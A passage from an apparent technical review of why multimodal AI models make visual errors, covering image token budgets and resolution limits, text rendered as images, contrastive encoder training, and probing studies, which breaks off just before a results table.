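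Zooming in is a simpler aid. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* describes a 27-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen 3.8, trained to crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering. It scored about 59.7% on PerceptionBench, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. When the developers gave it the same crops without enlarging them, it scored 52.2%. Enlarging a crop adds no information, so the difference must come from how the model processes small details once they are in its input.

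### Whether the puzzles resemble useful work

Tracing ropes on driftwood has little practical use, and a model that fails at such puzzles might still do useful visual work. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* offers some support for this. AI agents receive about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and have to draw its floor plan. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, exactly the human score. But people are evidently far from perfect at this task, so a model that matches them on it can still fail at tasks they find easy.

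Zhang, Tao and colleagues reply that their puzzles isolate operations that skilled work depends on. Radiologists have to search a whole X-ray, and an older eye-tracking study found that they never looked directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed. Scientists who map the brain follow nerve fibres through stacks of microscope images, and fingerprint examiners compare small details in two prints. These examples show that the work requires scanning, tracing and comparing, but a model that fails at tracing ropes might still trace nerve fibres, since training on one kind of image might teach the skill for that kind alone.

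Tests on realistic files show that models still make many mistakes in visual work, even with code and tools for inspecting images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), a joint project with Google DeepMind, has 200 tasks based on material such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 57% of the harder grading criteria, weighted by importance. These tasks also require knowledge and reasoning, so the scores do not show how many of the mistakes came from faulty perception.

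Limited evidence suggests that puzzle scores with tools are a better guide to how well models do practical work than scores without them. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5 without tools but lost to it with them. Claude Fable 5 also ranks higher than GPT-5.5 on Blueprint-Bench 2, where the models work as agents. This is only one pair of models, and their ActiveVision scores without tools differ by just six questions.

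A score of 10% on ActiveVision does not mean a model will get 90% of practical visual questions wrong, as Su and colleagues say of their own benchmark. Results by skill are more useful for deciding which answers to check. GPT-6 Astra solved 78.7% of the chart questions in HumanSightBench, even after the researchers had removed the easy ones, but an exact count from a crowded photograph is still likely to be wrong.

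## Image tokens and lost detail

Crowded photographs and long tangles of rope are full of small detail, and one explanation for the failures on them is that this detail never reaches the language backbone. The argument has three premises:

1. The system represents an image with a limited number of visual tokens, each covering a fixed square of pixels.
2. Detail too fine for those tokens is lost.
3. The tasks that models fail depend on the lost detail.

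### The arithmetic for one screenshot

Take a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels and a model that cuts images into patches of 16 by 16. The width holds 80 patches and the height 45, which makes 3,600. Many models then merge each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token, which leaves 900. (Because 45 is an odd number, a real system has to add or remove a strip of pixels. Padding the height to 736 gives 40 × 23 = 920 tokens.)

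Each token now covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A small letter on a screen takes up about 8 by 16 pixels, including the space around it, so a token in the middle of a paragraph has to represent about eight characters, four from each of two lines. A screenshot filled with such text would hold 45 lines of 160 characters, or 7,200 characters. English averages roughly four characters per text token, so the same content would take about 1,800 tokens as text, twice as many as the image uses.

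An eighth of a token can still hold a lot of information, because a token is a long list of numbers. A square of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and a visual token in Gemma 4 12B has 3,840 entries, which is enough to hold every pixel in the square. Merging patches therefore doesn't have to lose any detail, although training may still produce tokens that leave some out.

Shrinking the image is different. Once a system has reduced a letter to three pixels by six, no encoder can recover its shape.

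### Size limits and token charges

Providers limit image size because visual tokens require computation, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. If an image is over the limit, the system usually shrinks it before the model receives it.

OpenAI's developer guide gives the rules for counting image tokens in its models from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-4o, the system first fits the image into a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it if necessary so that the shorter side is at most 768 pixels. The image uses 85 tokens, plus 170 for each square of 512 by 512 pixels needed to cover it. Newer models use 1.2 tokens for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. Anthropic's models use one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, with limits that depend on the model. The standard limits are 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 tokens, and the high-resolution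 limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens, according to Anthropic's reference code.

The table applies these rules, at default settings, to a 4K screenshot (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). The last column shows what remains of a letter that took up 128 pixels on the screen.

| Model | Size received | Tokens charged | Pixels per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,365 × 768 | 1,105 | 16 |
| Claude, standard limit | 1,456 × 819 | 1,560 | 18 |
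| GPT-5.2 | 2,048 × 1,152 | 2,765 | 36 |
| Claude, high-resolution limit | 2,576 × 1,449 | 4,784 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3,840 × 2,160 | 9,792 | 128 |

GPT-4o received about an eighth of the screenshot's pixels, while GPT-6 Astra receives all of them. People with 4K monitors often double the text size, which would give each letter four times as many pixels as the table shows, but GPT-4o would still get only about 65 per letter.

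Image size limits have risen steeply. GPT-4o could receive at most about 1.6 million pixels (2,048 by 768). GPT-6 Astra accepts 30,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 31 million pixels, using up to 36,000 tokens. An old version of Anthropic's guide shows that its limit was already 1,568 pixels and about 1,600 tokens when Claude 3 Sonnet was current, so its high-resolution limit is about three times as high. Little has changed for small images. The 1,280 by 720 screenshot uses 1,105 tokens with GPT-4o and 1,104 with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model's rules require shrinking it.

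OpenAI's guide lists small text among its models' known weaknesses and advises users to enlarge it. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends the full-resolution setting for dense scans, screenshots, handwriting and tiny labels, because small details often get lost otherwise.

More pixels do not always help. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, tested GPT 5.6 Sol on finding objects for the computer vision company Roboflow. In a few images, the model drew boxes in seemingly random places, often in neat rows unrelated to the objects. OpenAI confirmed that the model becomes less stable on images of around 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially with little reasoning. Skalski advised shrinking or cropping large images before sending them.

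### What happens when text shrinks

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of lost detail. It describes a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that transcribes documents and was built to use as few visual tokens as possible. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the model's encoder starts with 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compresses them to 256 tokens, so each token covers 64 by 64 pixels. Two smaller modes shrink the page to 640 by 640 pixels (100 tokens) or 512 by 512 (64 tokens). Each token still covers 64 by 64 pixels, so the modes differ only in how much the page is shrunk.

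Wei and colleagues tested the two small modes on 100 pages of English. They calculated the compression ratio by dividing a page's text tokens by its visual tokens, and measured precision, the share of the transcription that was right.

| Text tokens on the page | Precision with 100 visual tokens | Precision with 64 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 98.5% (at 6.7×) | 96.5% (at 10.5×) |
| 800–900 | 96.8% (at 8.5×) | 83.8% (at 13.2×) |
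| 1,000–1,100 | 91.5% (at 10.6×) | 79.3% (at 16.5×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 87.1% (at 12.6×) | 59.1% (at 19.7×) |

The last row is based on only four pages, but the trend is steady. At four characters per text token, a compression ratio of 10 leaves about 100 pixels for each character, or roughly 7 by 14. A ratio of 20 leaves about 50, or roughly 5 by 10. Precision was around 97% down to 100 pixels per character and fell quickly with fewer pixels.

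Wei and colleagues offer two reasons for the decline: long texts become blurred at these sizes, and longer documents have more complicated layouts. Newspapers have both problems, with 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens on a page. Their edit distance, which is 0 for a perfect transcription and close to 1 for a useless one, was 0.94 with 64 image tokens and about 0.10 in the highest-resolution mode. Slides reached 0.12 with only 64 image tokens.

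These results overstate how much detail the image tokens keep, because a language model can guess a blurred word from the words around it. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of DeepSeek-OCR's precision came from guessing. Replacing some words with absurd ones of a similar kind, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker", lowered precision by 11 points with 64 image tokens but by less than one point with 256, so the model relied on guessing mainly when it had few tokens. In one case it read "Squeaker" as "Square".

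A further test used documents made entirely of random letters, so the model couldn't use its knowledge of English to guess the text. Precision fell most when the page was compressed into the fewest visual tokens. It dropped from 88.0% to 19.8% with 64 tokens, from 95.2% to 42.1% with 100 and from 97.9% to 61.7% with 256.

But lack of detail cannot fully explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that normally uses far more tokens per page, dropped from 98.7% to 56.8% on the same documents. PaddleOCR-v5, a small conventional system that first finds the text and then recognises its characters, dropped only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the letters in the images were legible. The general models may have had trouble writing the answer as well as reading the image, since they get very little practice producing random strings in training.

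Liang and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-OCR's transcriptions fail completely once a text reaches about 8,500 tokens (10,500 in one mode), which they attribute to a limit on how much a fixed set of visual tokens can hold. That explanation fits the errors that began near 3,000 tokens. A simpler possible explanation for the complete failure is that DeepSeek trained the model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens. To transcribe a longer text, the model must write a longer sequence than any it was trained on, which would affect every mode at about the same point, however sharp the image.

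### Text that costs less as a picture

Several groups have tried to shorten long inputs by replacing typed text with pictures that take fewer tokens. This would seriously harm performance if visual tokens generally lost the information models need.

Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, asked models to find a number hidden in a long passage of irrelevant text. They drew the passage as one image and kept adding text until accuracy fell more than three points below the score for typed text. Up to that limit, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97% to 99% with the image, using 39% to 47% fewer tokens than for typed text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did as well with 51% to 58% fewer. The models must have read the number in the image, because they couldn't have guessed it from the surrounding text. Beyond the limit, accuracy dropped sharply.

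Those savings depend on how providers count tokens. OpenAI charges 1.62 tokens per square of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-4.1-mini, so the 783 tokens it billed for the smallest image correspond to only 475 squares. Measured in pixels, the two models performed similarly, and both stayed accurate until a character had only about 80 to 95 pixels. DeepSeek-OCR began to fail in nearly the same range, although it had to transcribe whole pages. It reached 10× compression, compared with about 2× for the others, largely because each of its tokens covers four or five times as many pixels. Those pixels still held enough detail to read, so packing more of them into each token did little harm by itself.

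Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Glyph*, trained an open model with 9 billion parameters to read text drawn as images. They rendered the training documents in many styles and used another language model to search for the best font size, spacing and resolution. The novel *Jane Eyre*, for example, takes about 240,000 text tokens but only 80,000 visual tokens, so as images it fits into a model that accepts 128,000.

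On a benchmark of retrieval and similar tasks over long texts, Cheng and colleagues varied the resolution of the same trained model.

| Test | Compression | Score from pictures | Score from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6–1.9× | 97–99% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.0–2.4× | 98–99% | 100% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 120 dots per inch | 1.2× | 94.7% | 86–89% |
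| Cheng and colleagues, 96 dots per inch | 2.2× | 91.2% | 86–89% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 72 dots per inch | 4.0× | 72.2% | 86–89% |

The text scores in the last three rows come from four other models of about the same size, so they show only that Glyph was competitive. Glyph's own score fell 3.5 points when compression rose from 1.2× to 2.2×, and another 19 points at 4.0×.

Compression lowered scores a little more when most of the text mattered. Li and colleagues had models summarise news articles from pictures of the text that used 62% to 67% fewer tokens than the text itself. GPT-4.1-mini's score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 16.3 to 15.3, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 17.7 to 15.5. Both models still scored higher with pictures than with text shortened by either of two established programs that delete less important words, though Qwen's lead over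 the better program was small.

The method handles exact strings poorly. Cheng and colleagues left one task out of their benchmark because it required models to reproduce UUIDs, which are long random identifiers made of letters and digits. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro often put characters in the wrong order or mistook one for another. A user who sends a contract as an image can probably trust the model's summary, but should check any account numbers it copies.

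### Long documents as page images

Models also lose accuracy when they read documents of several pages as images, which can look like another effect of lost detail. *ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) converted the documents or answer options in standard text benchmarks into images of A4 pages in 12-point type and left the questions as text. All nine models tested did worse overall with the images than with text. Losses averaged 1.5% to 6.6% on material of up to one page and generally grew with length. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.4% on one page and 30.6% on two or three. GPT-4o, the most robust of the leading models, lost 1.5% and 8.6%.

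However, every page had the same type size and resolution, so a letter on the eighth page was as sharp as a letter on the first. The losses also grew as the questions got harder, even when the images covered a single page or less.

In *TIL* (2025), Clavié and Brand tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on page images at resolutions from 72 to 300 pixels per inch and found that resolution made almost no difference. An A4 page is 595 by 841 pixels at the lowest resolution, which looks blurry to a person, and 2,481 by 3,507 at the highest. This does not contradict the results for DeepSeek-OCR, because the long documents had about 670 text tokens per page, so even the blurriest version had nearly 190 pixels per character, well above the range where reading starts to fail.

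The models' mistakes also overlapped little. For any two models, only 20% to 35% of the questions that at least one answered differently from text than from images affected both, and no question affected more than seven of the nine models. If illegible print had been the cause, most of the models should have had trouble with the same pages.

*VTCBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tests reading text in images separately from making connections with what was read. It hides facts in essays and renders the essays as images that use half as many tokens as the text would. In one task, the question shares words with the hidden fact. In the other, the two have few words in common, and the model must use common knowledge to connect them. With only 1,000 tokens of text, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.2% on the first task and 23.3% on the second. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model of the same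 family and size, scored 98.9% and 94.2% on typed text.

The pictures were equally dense in both tasks, so Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the print in the task it failed. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-8B are different models, so some of the difference in their results may not come from the pictures. But Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly as well on a variant of the benchmark with more varied images as it did on typed text, so compressed pictures of text can preserve the information a strong model needs.

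### The case against text tokens

Some researchers argue that the flawed step is the tokenization of text. A tokenizer's fixed vocabulary works poorly for misspelled words and for languages that are rare in its training sample. A misspelling can replace one familiar token with several unrelated ones, and a two-word Kyrgyz phrase meaning "world knowledge" becomes 11 tokens. People, by contrast, recognise words largely by shape and can read a sentence whose letters are scrambled.

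In *See the Text*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called SeeTok on this idea. It draws all input text as an image in a 7-pixel font and passes it through the vision encoder of an existing multimodal model, so the only text tokens the backbone receives are those it has generated. They trained small add-on layers in the encoder and the backbone on 658,000 instruction examples drawn as images.

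The tests covered five sets of questions, including trivia, the knowledge test MMLU and sorting film reviews by sentiment. Qwen2.5-VL 3B averaged 37.3 from ordinary text. From images, it averaged 27.3 before the extra training and 37.8 after. On the trivia questions, it used 4.43 times fewer tokens with images than with ordinary text and answered in 3.3 seconds instead of 5.0.

The averages are equal, but the results vary by test. SeeTok gained 15.6 points on sentiment but lost 9.4 on MMLU, and across the four other tests it averaged 36.1 to the text version's 39.4. The text version was the original model without the extra training, so some of SeeTok's gain may come from practice in following instructions. Xing and colleagues attribute the remaining loss on MMLU to the backbone having learned from typed text, and expect that pretraining on pictures of text would reduce it.

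In translation from five widely used languages into English, SeeTok averaged 65.2 on COMET-22, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 60.7 for the text version, which still did better on German. SeeTok reduced token counts most for languages that tokenizers handle badly, such as Georgian, which needed 13 times fewer tokens. It also lost less accuracy than the text version when the researchers introduced typing errors.

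That tolerance for errors is a problem in transcription. DeepSeek-OCR turned the scrambled word "ayreadl" back into "already", which would help a translator, but a transcription should keep the original spelling. Recognising whole word shapes helps a model get the meaning of damaged text but makes it less reliable about what the page contains.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the SeeTok paper. Text tokens are a poor format for some languages and notations, such as the chess notation in SEAM, and a small model can learn to do without them. In English, and on questions that draw on a model's knowledge, models still did better with the typed version.

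SeeTok's font leaves only about 44 pixels per character, less than half of what DeepSeek-OCR needed for reliable transcription. Yet training raised the model's image-based MMLU score from 32.3 to 52.5 without adding pixels. Much of the original drop must therefore have come from how the model processed the image rather than from lost detail.

### Which failures lost detail can explain

Lost detail explains failures on small print well. When shrinking leaves a letter fewer than about 80 to 100 pixels, errors increase sharply, especially in names, serial numbers and identifiers, which the model can't guess from context. A small label on a 4K screen fell far below that range under GPT-4o's rules, and still would under Claude's high-resolution limit. GPT-6 Astra receives the same label at full size, so this cause of error is disappearing from the models with the highest limits, though they use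 many more tokens per image.

It also explains part of the trouble with small objects in large pictures. The crop-and-enlarge model from the previous section did 7.5 points worse on PerceptionBench when its crops were not enlarged, so some detail in the pixels must have been lost or gone unused when fewer visual tokens represented it. Even with enlarged crops, the model missed 40% of the questions.

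Many of the other failures involve large, clear text or objects. Qwen3-VL-8B failed most of the printed word problems that GPT-5.2 read easily, and InternVL3-14B gave inconsistent answers even to questions it had transcribed perfectly. Each picture in TokenSwap showed a single object, and the misread "cirto" was in a speech bubble drawn for people to read at a glance.

Failures on ActiveVision's tangles of rope are harder to classify, because following a thin curve requires fine detail. But shrinking is an unlikely cause of GPT-5.5's failure there, since by default the model receives images of up to 10,000 patches without shrinking. Either the encoder does not record which stretches of rope connect, or its vectors contain this information and the backbone does not use it.

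## The vision encoder and how it is trained

Whether an encoder records which stretches of rope in an image are connected depends on what it had to learn in training. Most encoders had to learn to match photographs to captions.

### Matching images to captions

The standard method is contrastive training, which OpenAI used for CLIP in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder f, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder g, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. At each step, training takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and computes a score for every possible pairing:

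sᵢⱼ = f(imageᵢ) · g(captionⱼ) / τ

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. CLIP first scales every vector to length 1, so the sum is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and lower when they don't. The number τ, which training also adjusts, sets how far apart the scores can spread. The loss is then

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

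The fraction containing sᵢⱼ is the probability of picking the right caption for picture i from all the captions in the batch. The fraction containing sⱼᵢ is the probability of picking the right picture for caption i. The loss is small when both probabilities are high for every pair.

Suppose a batch holds photographs of a dog, a bowl of soup and a bus, with these scores:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" | "a red bus" |
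|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup photo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bus photo | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For the dog photo, the probability of the right caption is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e²), or 84%. The loss for the whole batch is 0.25, compared with 1.10 for guessing, where all nine scores are equal. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores on the diagonal and lower the others.

Telling a dog from a bowl of soup takes very little detail. Real batches contain thousands of pairs, so some of the choices are much finer, but a visual detail still helps only if it bears on the captions. Take two photos that both have the caption "a dog on a beach", one of a dog asleep and one of a dog running. The captions are identical, so g gives them the same vector. If both photos land in one batch, call their scores with that caption a and b. Leaving out the rest of the batch, the part of the loss for picking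 the right picture is

−log( eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) ) − log( eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) )

This is smallest when a = b. If the photos are in different batches, training pulls each one's vector towards the same caption vector. Either way, the two photos tend to end up with nearly the same vector, even though one dog is asleep and the other is running.

The vectors can still differ in ways that don't change any caption score, and a caption that mentions running would separate them. But according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), training data contain plenty of named objects and fewer captions that give the size, shape and position of lines.

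### Learning from images alone

Meta's DINOv2, from 2023, learned without captions. Its training makes several crops of one image, changes their colours and blurs some of them. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process these crops. The student learns to produce the same output from a small crop as the teacher does from a large one. The student also receives images with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's, and an extra step keeps the two copies from producing the same output for every image.

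If a hidden patch contains the dog's hind leg, the student has to use the rest of the body to work out how the leg is bent. Whether the dog is sleeping or running therefore affects the loss, whatever the caption would have been. But changing the colours of the crops teaches the network to discount colour, and nothing in the training connects a picture to words.

### *Eyes Wide Shut* and what has changed since

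*Eyes Wide Shut* (2024) looked for visual differences that CLIP misses. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with nearly the same embedding in CLIP (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but clearly different embeddings in DINOv2 (below 0.6). For 150 of these pairs, they identified the difference CLIP had missed and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. They called the resulting test MMVP.

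People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. Three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, scored below that. This would be expected if they couldn't tell the two images apart, because a model that gives the same answer for both always fails the pair. OpenAI's GPT-4V did better than random guessing but scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

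The questions fell into nine groups, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. The researchers then tested CLIP-style encoders directly, asking them to match images with short descriptions. Larger encoders with more training data improved clearly on only two groups, colour and the state an object is in. The largest, with 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3% accuracy, while one with a fifth as many averaged 39.3%. Each group had only 15 pairs, so one pair changed a group's score by 6.7 points. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP, tended to do badly on the same groups as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

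The researchers also mixed DINOv2's vectors into LLaVA's input. Increasing DINOv2's share improved LLaVA's answers on MMVP until the share passed about 75%, but made the model worse at following instructions. Placing visual tokens from both encoders side by side improved the answers without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions.

This was good evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carried over into the models of the time, but the method was biased because it kept only pairs that CLIP confused and DINOv2 did not, so it could not find DINOv2's blind spots. CLIP's training also compares one summary vector per image, while a multimodal model usually receives a vector for each patch, which may keep details that the summary has lost.

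Nearly three years later, leading models have almost mastered MMVP. Developers have also generally moved from freezing the encoder to updating it along with the backbone, though Brown and colleagues list Muse Glimmer, a 2026 model meant to run on personal devices, among those with a frozen encoder. But developers changed their data, model sizes and training methods over the same period, so the higher scores do not show that better encoders were responsible.

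### The case against separate training

The argument that *Eyes Wide Shut* started can be put in four steps:

1. Developers usually train the encoder by itself first, to match images with captions.
2. That training drops visual distinctions that captions rarely mention.
3. Training the encoder and the backbone together afterwards does not bring the distinctions back.
4. The questions that models fail depend on them.

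*Eyes Wide Shut* supports the second step and, for 2023 models, the fourth. It did not test the third, because LLaVA keeps its encoder frozen. If the third step is right, an encoder trained from random weights together with the backbone should outperform one pretrained separately.

Published models differ in data, size and compute at the same time, so comparing them can't settle this. Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, therefore trained every part of their models themselves, with the same backbone design and the same sources of text and images. They counted all the compute used for each model, including any pretraining of its encoder. If pretraining the encoder uses 15% of the total compute, only 85% is left for training the whole model.

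The researchers tested three features that usually come together in a vision encoder: pretraining, dedicated capacity (parameters that only visual tokens use), and placement (a standard encoder finishes before visual and text tokens interact). They scored the models on 16 sets of questions about images, in four equally weighted categories: general, knowledge, text and charts, and vision-centred.

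### Pretraining made little difference

Brown and colleagues pretrained vision encoders for a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone in four ways. One was contrastive, one used images alone, and two used captioning. When pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of the compute, all four did about as well as the encoder trained from scratch with the backbone. When it took 60%, the models did clearly worse on both image questions and text, because too little compute was left for the rest of the training.

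Developers can often download a pretrained encoder for free, so Brown and colleagues gave every model the same joint training and did not count the compute used for pretraining. When they increased the compute for contrastive pretraining more than sixfold, a simple classifier using the encoder's vectors to name the main object in a photo improved from 80.4% to 84.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But the finished model answered questions about images best after the shortest pretraining, and a model whose encoder was trained from scratch did equally well.

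These results count against the third step of the argument, at least when the whole model starts from scratch. Joint training repaired any damage that pretraining had done to the encoder. Pretraining did not help either, which casts doubt on the common assumption that a good encoder needs its own pretraining on billions of captioned images. The image-only encoder did no better than the others, although DINOv2 had looked like the remedy in 2024.

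However, the jointly trained encoder also learned from captions, so its training also did little to make it record whether the dog was running if the caption didn't say. These captions came from another multimodal model and were probably more detailed than the ones people post online, but pretraining the encoder on the same captions made little difference. The experiment therefore tests whether it matters when the encoder is trained, but not whether text is enough to train it well.

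### Parameters reserved for images

Removing the encoder altogether did make a difference. The table compares the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone alone with versions that have 0.4 billion extra parameters in various places.

| Where the extra parameters go | All image questions | Text and charts | Vision-centred | Text-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | 44.4% | 38.2% | 46.5% | 49.7% |
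| First 8 of 28 layers, visual tokens only | 45.0% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| First 8 layers, all tokens | 42.3% | 30.8% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Last 8 layers, visual tokens only | 35.1% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 49.8% |
| Wider and deeper backbone, all tokens | 38.8% | 25.1% | 43.7% | 51.4% |
| No extra parameters, no encoder | 39.0% | 25.2% | 45.0% | 50.7% |

The model without an encoder scored 5.4 points lower on image questions than the model with one. When its backbone was given as many extra parameters as the encoder has, only its text scores rose, because text tokens used the parameters too. Most of the loss was in reading text and charts, where the difference was 13 points, compared with 1.5 on vision-centred questions.

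The parameters reserved for images did not have to sit in a separate encoder. In the second row of the table, each of the backbone's first eight layers has an extra network that processes only visual tokens:

h′ = h + F(N(h)) + m ΔF(N(h))

Here h is a token's vector and N rescales it. F is the layer's usual network, which all tokens share, and ΔF is the added network. The switch m is 1 for a visual token and 0 for a text token. This design matched the separate encoder. The same parameters in the last eight layers did not help, perhaps because visual tokens benefit most from their own processing while they are still close to raw pixels.

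Models without a vision encoder needed about three times as much compute to match models with one, across five backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. An earlier study by Shukor and colleagues (2025) found the two designs about equal. Brown and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a learning rate that may have been too low for the encoder, and to a way of averaging text and image results that hid the difference.

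The size of the penalty may depend on how a model takes in images. A four-layer patch network like Inkling's did badly on images of 224 by 224 pixels, at 35.9%, but matched the encoder when it compressed images of 640 by 640 pixels into the same number of tokens, 256. Thinking Machines has nonetheless gone back to an encoder, with 292 million parameters, for Inkling 2 Small.

### Recognising objects by shape

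If learning from captions were the main cause of poor vision, networks trained in other ways should see images more like people do. In a September 2026 study in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 image-recognition networks of many designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate the cues that people and networks might use. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, without an outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape.

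No network reproduced the human pattern in every condition. When only the silhouette was left, the networks consistently did worse than people. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that the networks sometimes mistook altered images for crossword puzzles.

Kato and colleagues attribute this to networks relying mainly on local details and textures, while people give priority to the whole form. Researchers still disagree about that. The usual evidence comes from hybrid images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, where a network's answer shows which cue it relies on more. Burgert and colleagues at the Berlin institute BIFOLD instead suppressed one cue at a time, and concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a common type, are not biased towards texture (BIFOLD's *Rethinking how models "see"*). Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't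 See Shape*, holds that these networks are biased because of their architecture, so more data won't help. Most encoders in multimodal models are Vision Transformers, whose attention can link distant patches from the first layer, so Kayyam's explanation does not directly apply to them.

A silhouette also shows only part of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows convey shape too, and a black silhouette removes them all. The *iScience* result therefore shows a weakness specifically in recognising things from their outline. Complete multimodal models seem to be improving quickly at this, since GPT-6 Astra has a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HumanSightBench's outline questions.

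### What is left of the argument

The argument is strongest when vision is added to a finished language model, which is how developers most often use a pretrained encoder. Brown and colleagues trained a language model on a trillion tokens of text, then continued its training with images added. The contrastive encoder did worse than the one trained from scratch, even though the comparison did not count the compute used to pretrain it. The gap was largest on text, charts and vision-centred questions. They argue that contrastive vectors miss fine detail, and that a language model already reliant on text is poorly placed to correct for this. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits what *Eyes Wide Shut* found.

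The study pretrained its own encoders on the same images it used for the rest of training, so an encoder like SigLIP 2, which was trained on far more data, might have done better. Its largest backbone had 6.4 billion parameters, and the images in the main training were only 224 pixels wide. The leading companies publish little about their encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's trouble with counting starts in its encoder.

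An average over 16 benchmarks could also hide a lasting weakness in a narrow skill such as following a curve. A more direct check for that kind of failure is to test whether the encoder's vectors in a finished model contain the correct answer when the model gets it wrong.

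## Visual information that the language model does not use

A model can get a question about a picture wrong even though its internal vectors contain the right answer. Some researchers think this is the main cause of visual errors. They think the information reaches the language backbone, which does not use it and instead answers with what is usually true. For example, it might answer that a dog has four legs when the picture shows five.

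Unused visual information explains an error only if three conditions hold. The visual tokens must contain the answer, the backbone must be able to extract it, and the model's answer must come from something other than the relevant detail in the image, such as the wording of the question or general knowledge.

### Probes and blind baselines

Researchers check the first condition by probing, which means reading an answer directly from a model's vectors without using the text it writes. Suppose the question is whether a traffic light is red. A researcher runs many pictures of traffic lights through the model, saves the vector h of the visual token that covers each light, and fits a simple classifier:

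p(red) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant c but does not change the model. If the classifier labels new pictures correctly, the vectors must contain something that correlates with the colour of the light.

Some probes need no training. To find which of four points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another, a researcher can compare the vectors of the patches at those points:

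sₖ = (r · oₖ) / (‖r‖ ‖oₖ‖)

Here r is the vector at the marked point and oₖ is the vector at option k. The value sₖ reaches 1 when r and oₖ point the same way, and the probe's answer is the option with the highest sₖ.

The third condition requires a blind baseline, the score a model gets when the researcher removes the image or replaces it with a blank one. A model can score well without seeing the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that models sometimes kept their scores without images because they gave the same answer every time and that answer matched a common label.

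### Six tasks with and without the language model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods on six tasks that need almost no knowledge. In three of them, the model matches a point in one picture to one of four points in another. The right point may be the same spot in a scene under different lighting or from another angle, the same part of a similar object (such as the left ear of another cat), or a part with the same function (such as a handle). In each of the other three, the model picks the nearer of two objects, the painting in the same style as a reference painting, or the picture that shows a different object from the rest.

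The researchers tested four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and one trained to label ImageNet photographs. They used models that connect each encoder to the same language model, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The encoder and the language model both stayed frozen, so the encoder in each full model was identical to the one they probed. The table shows the results for DINOv2.

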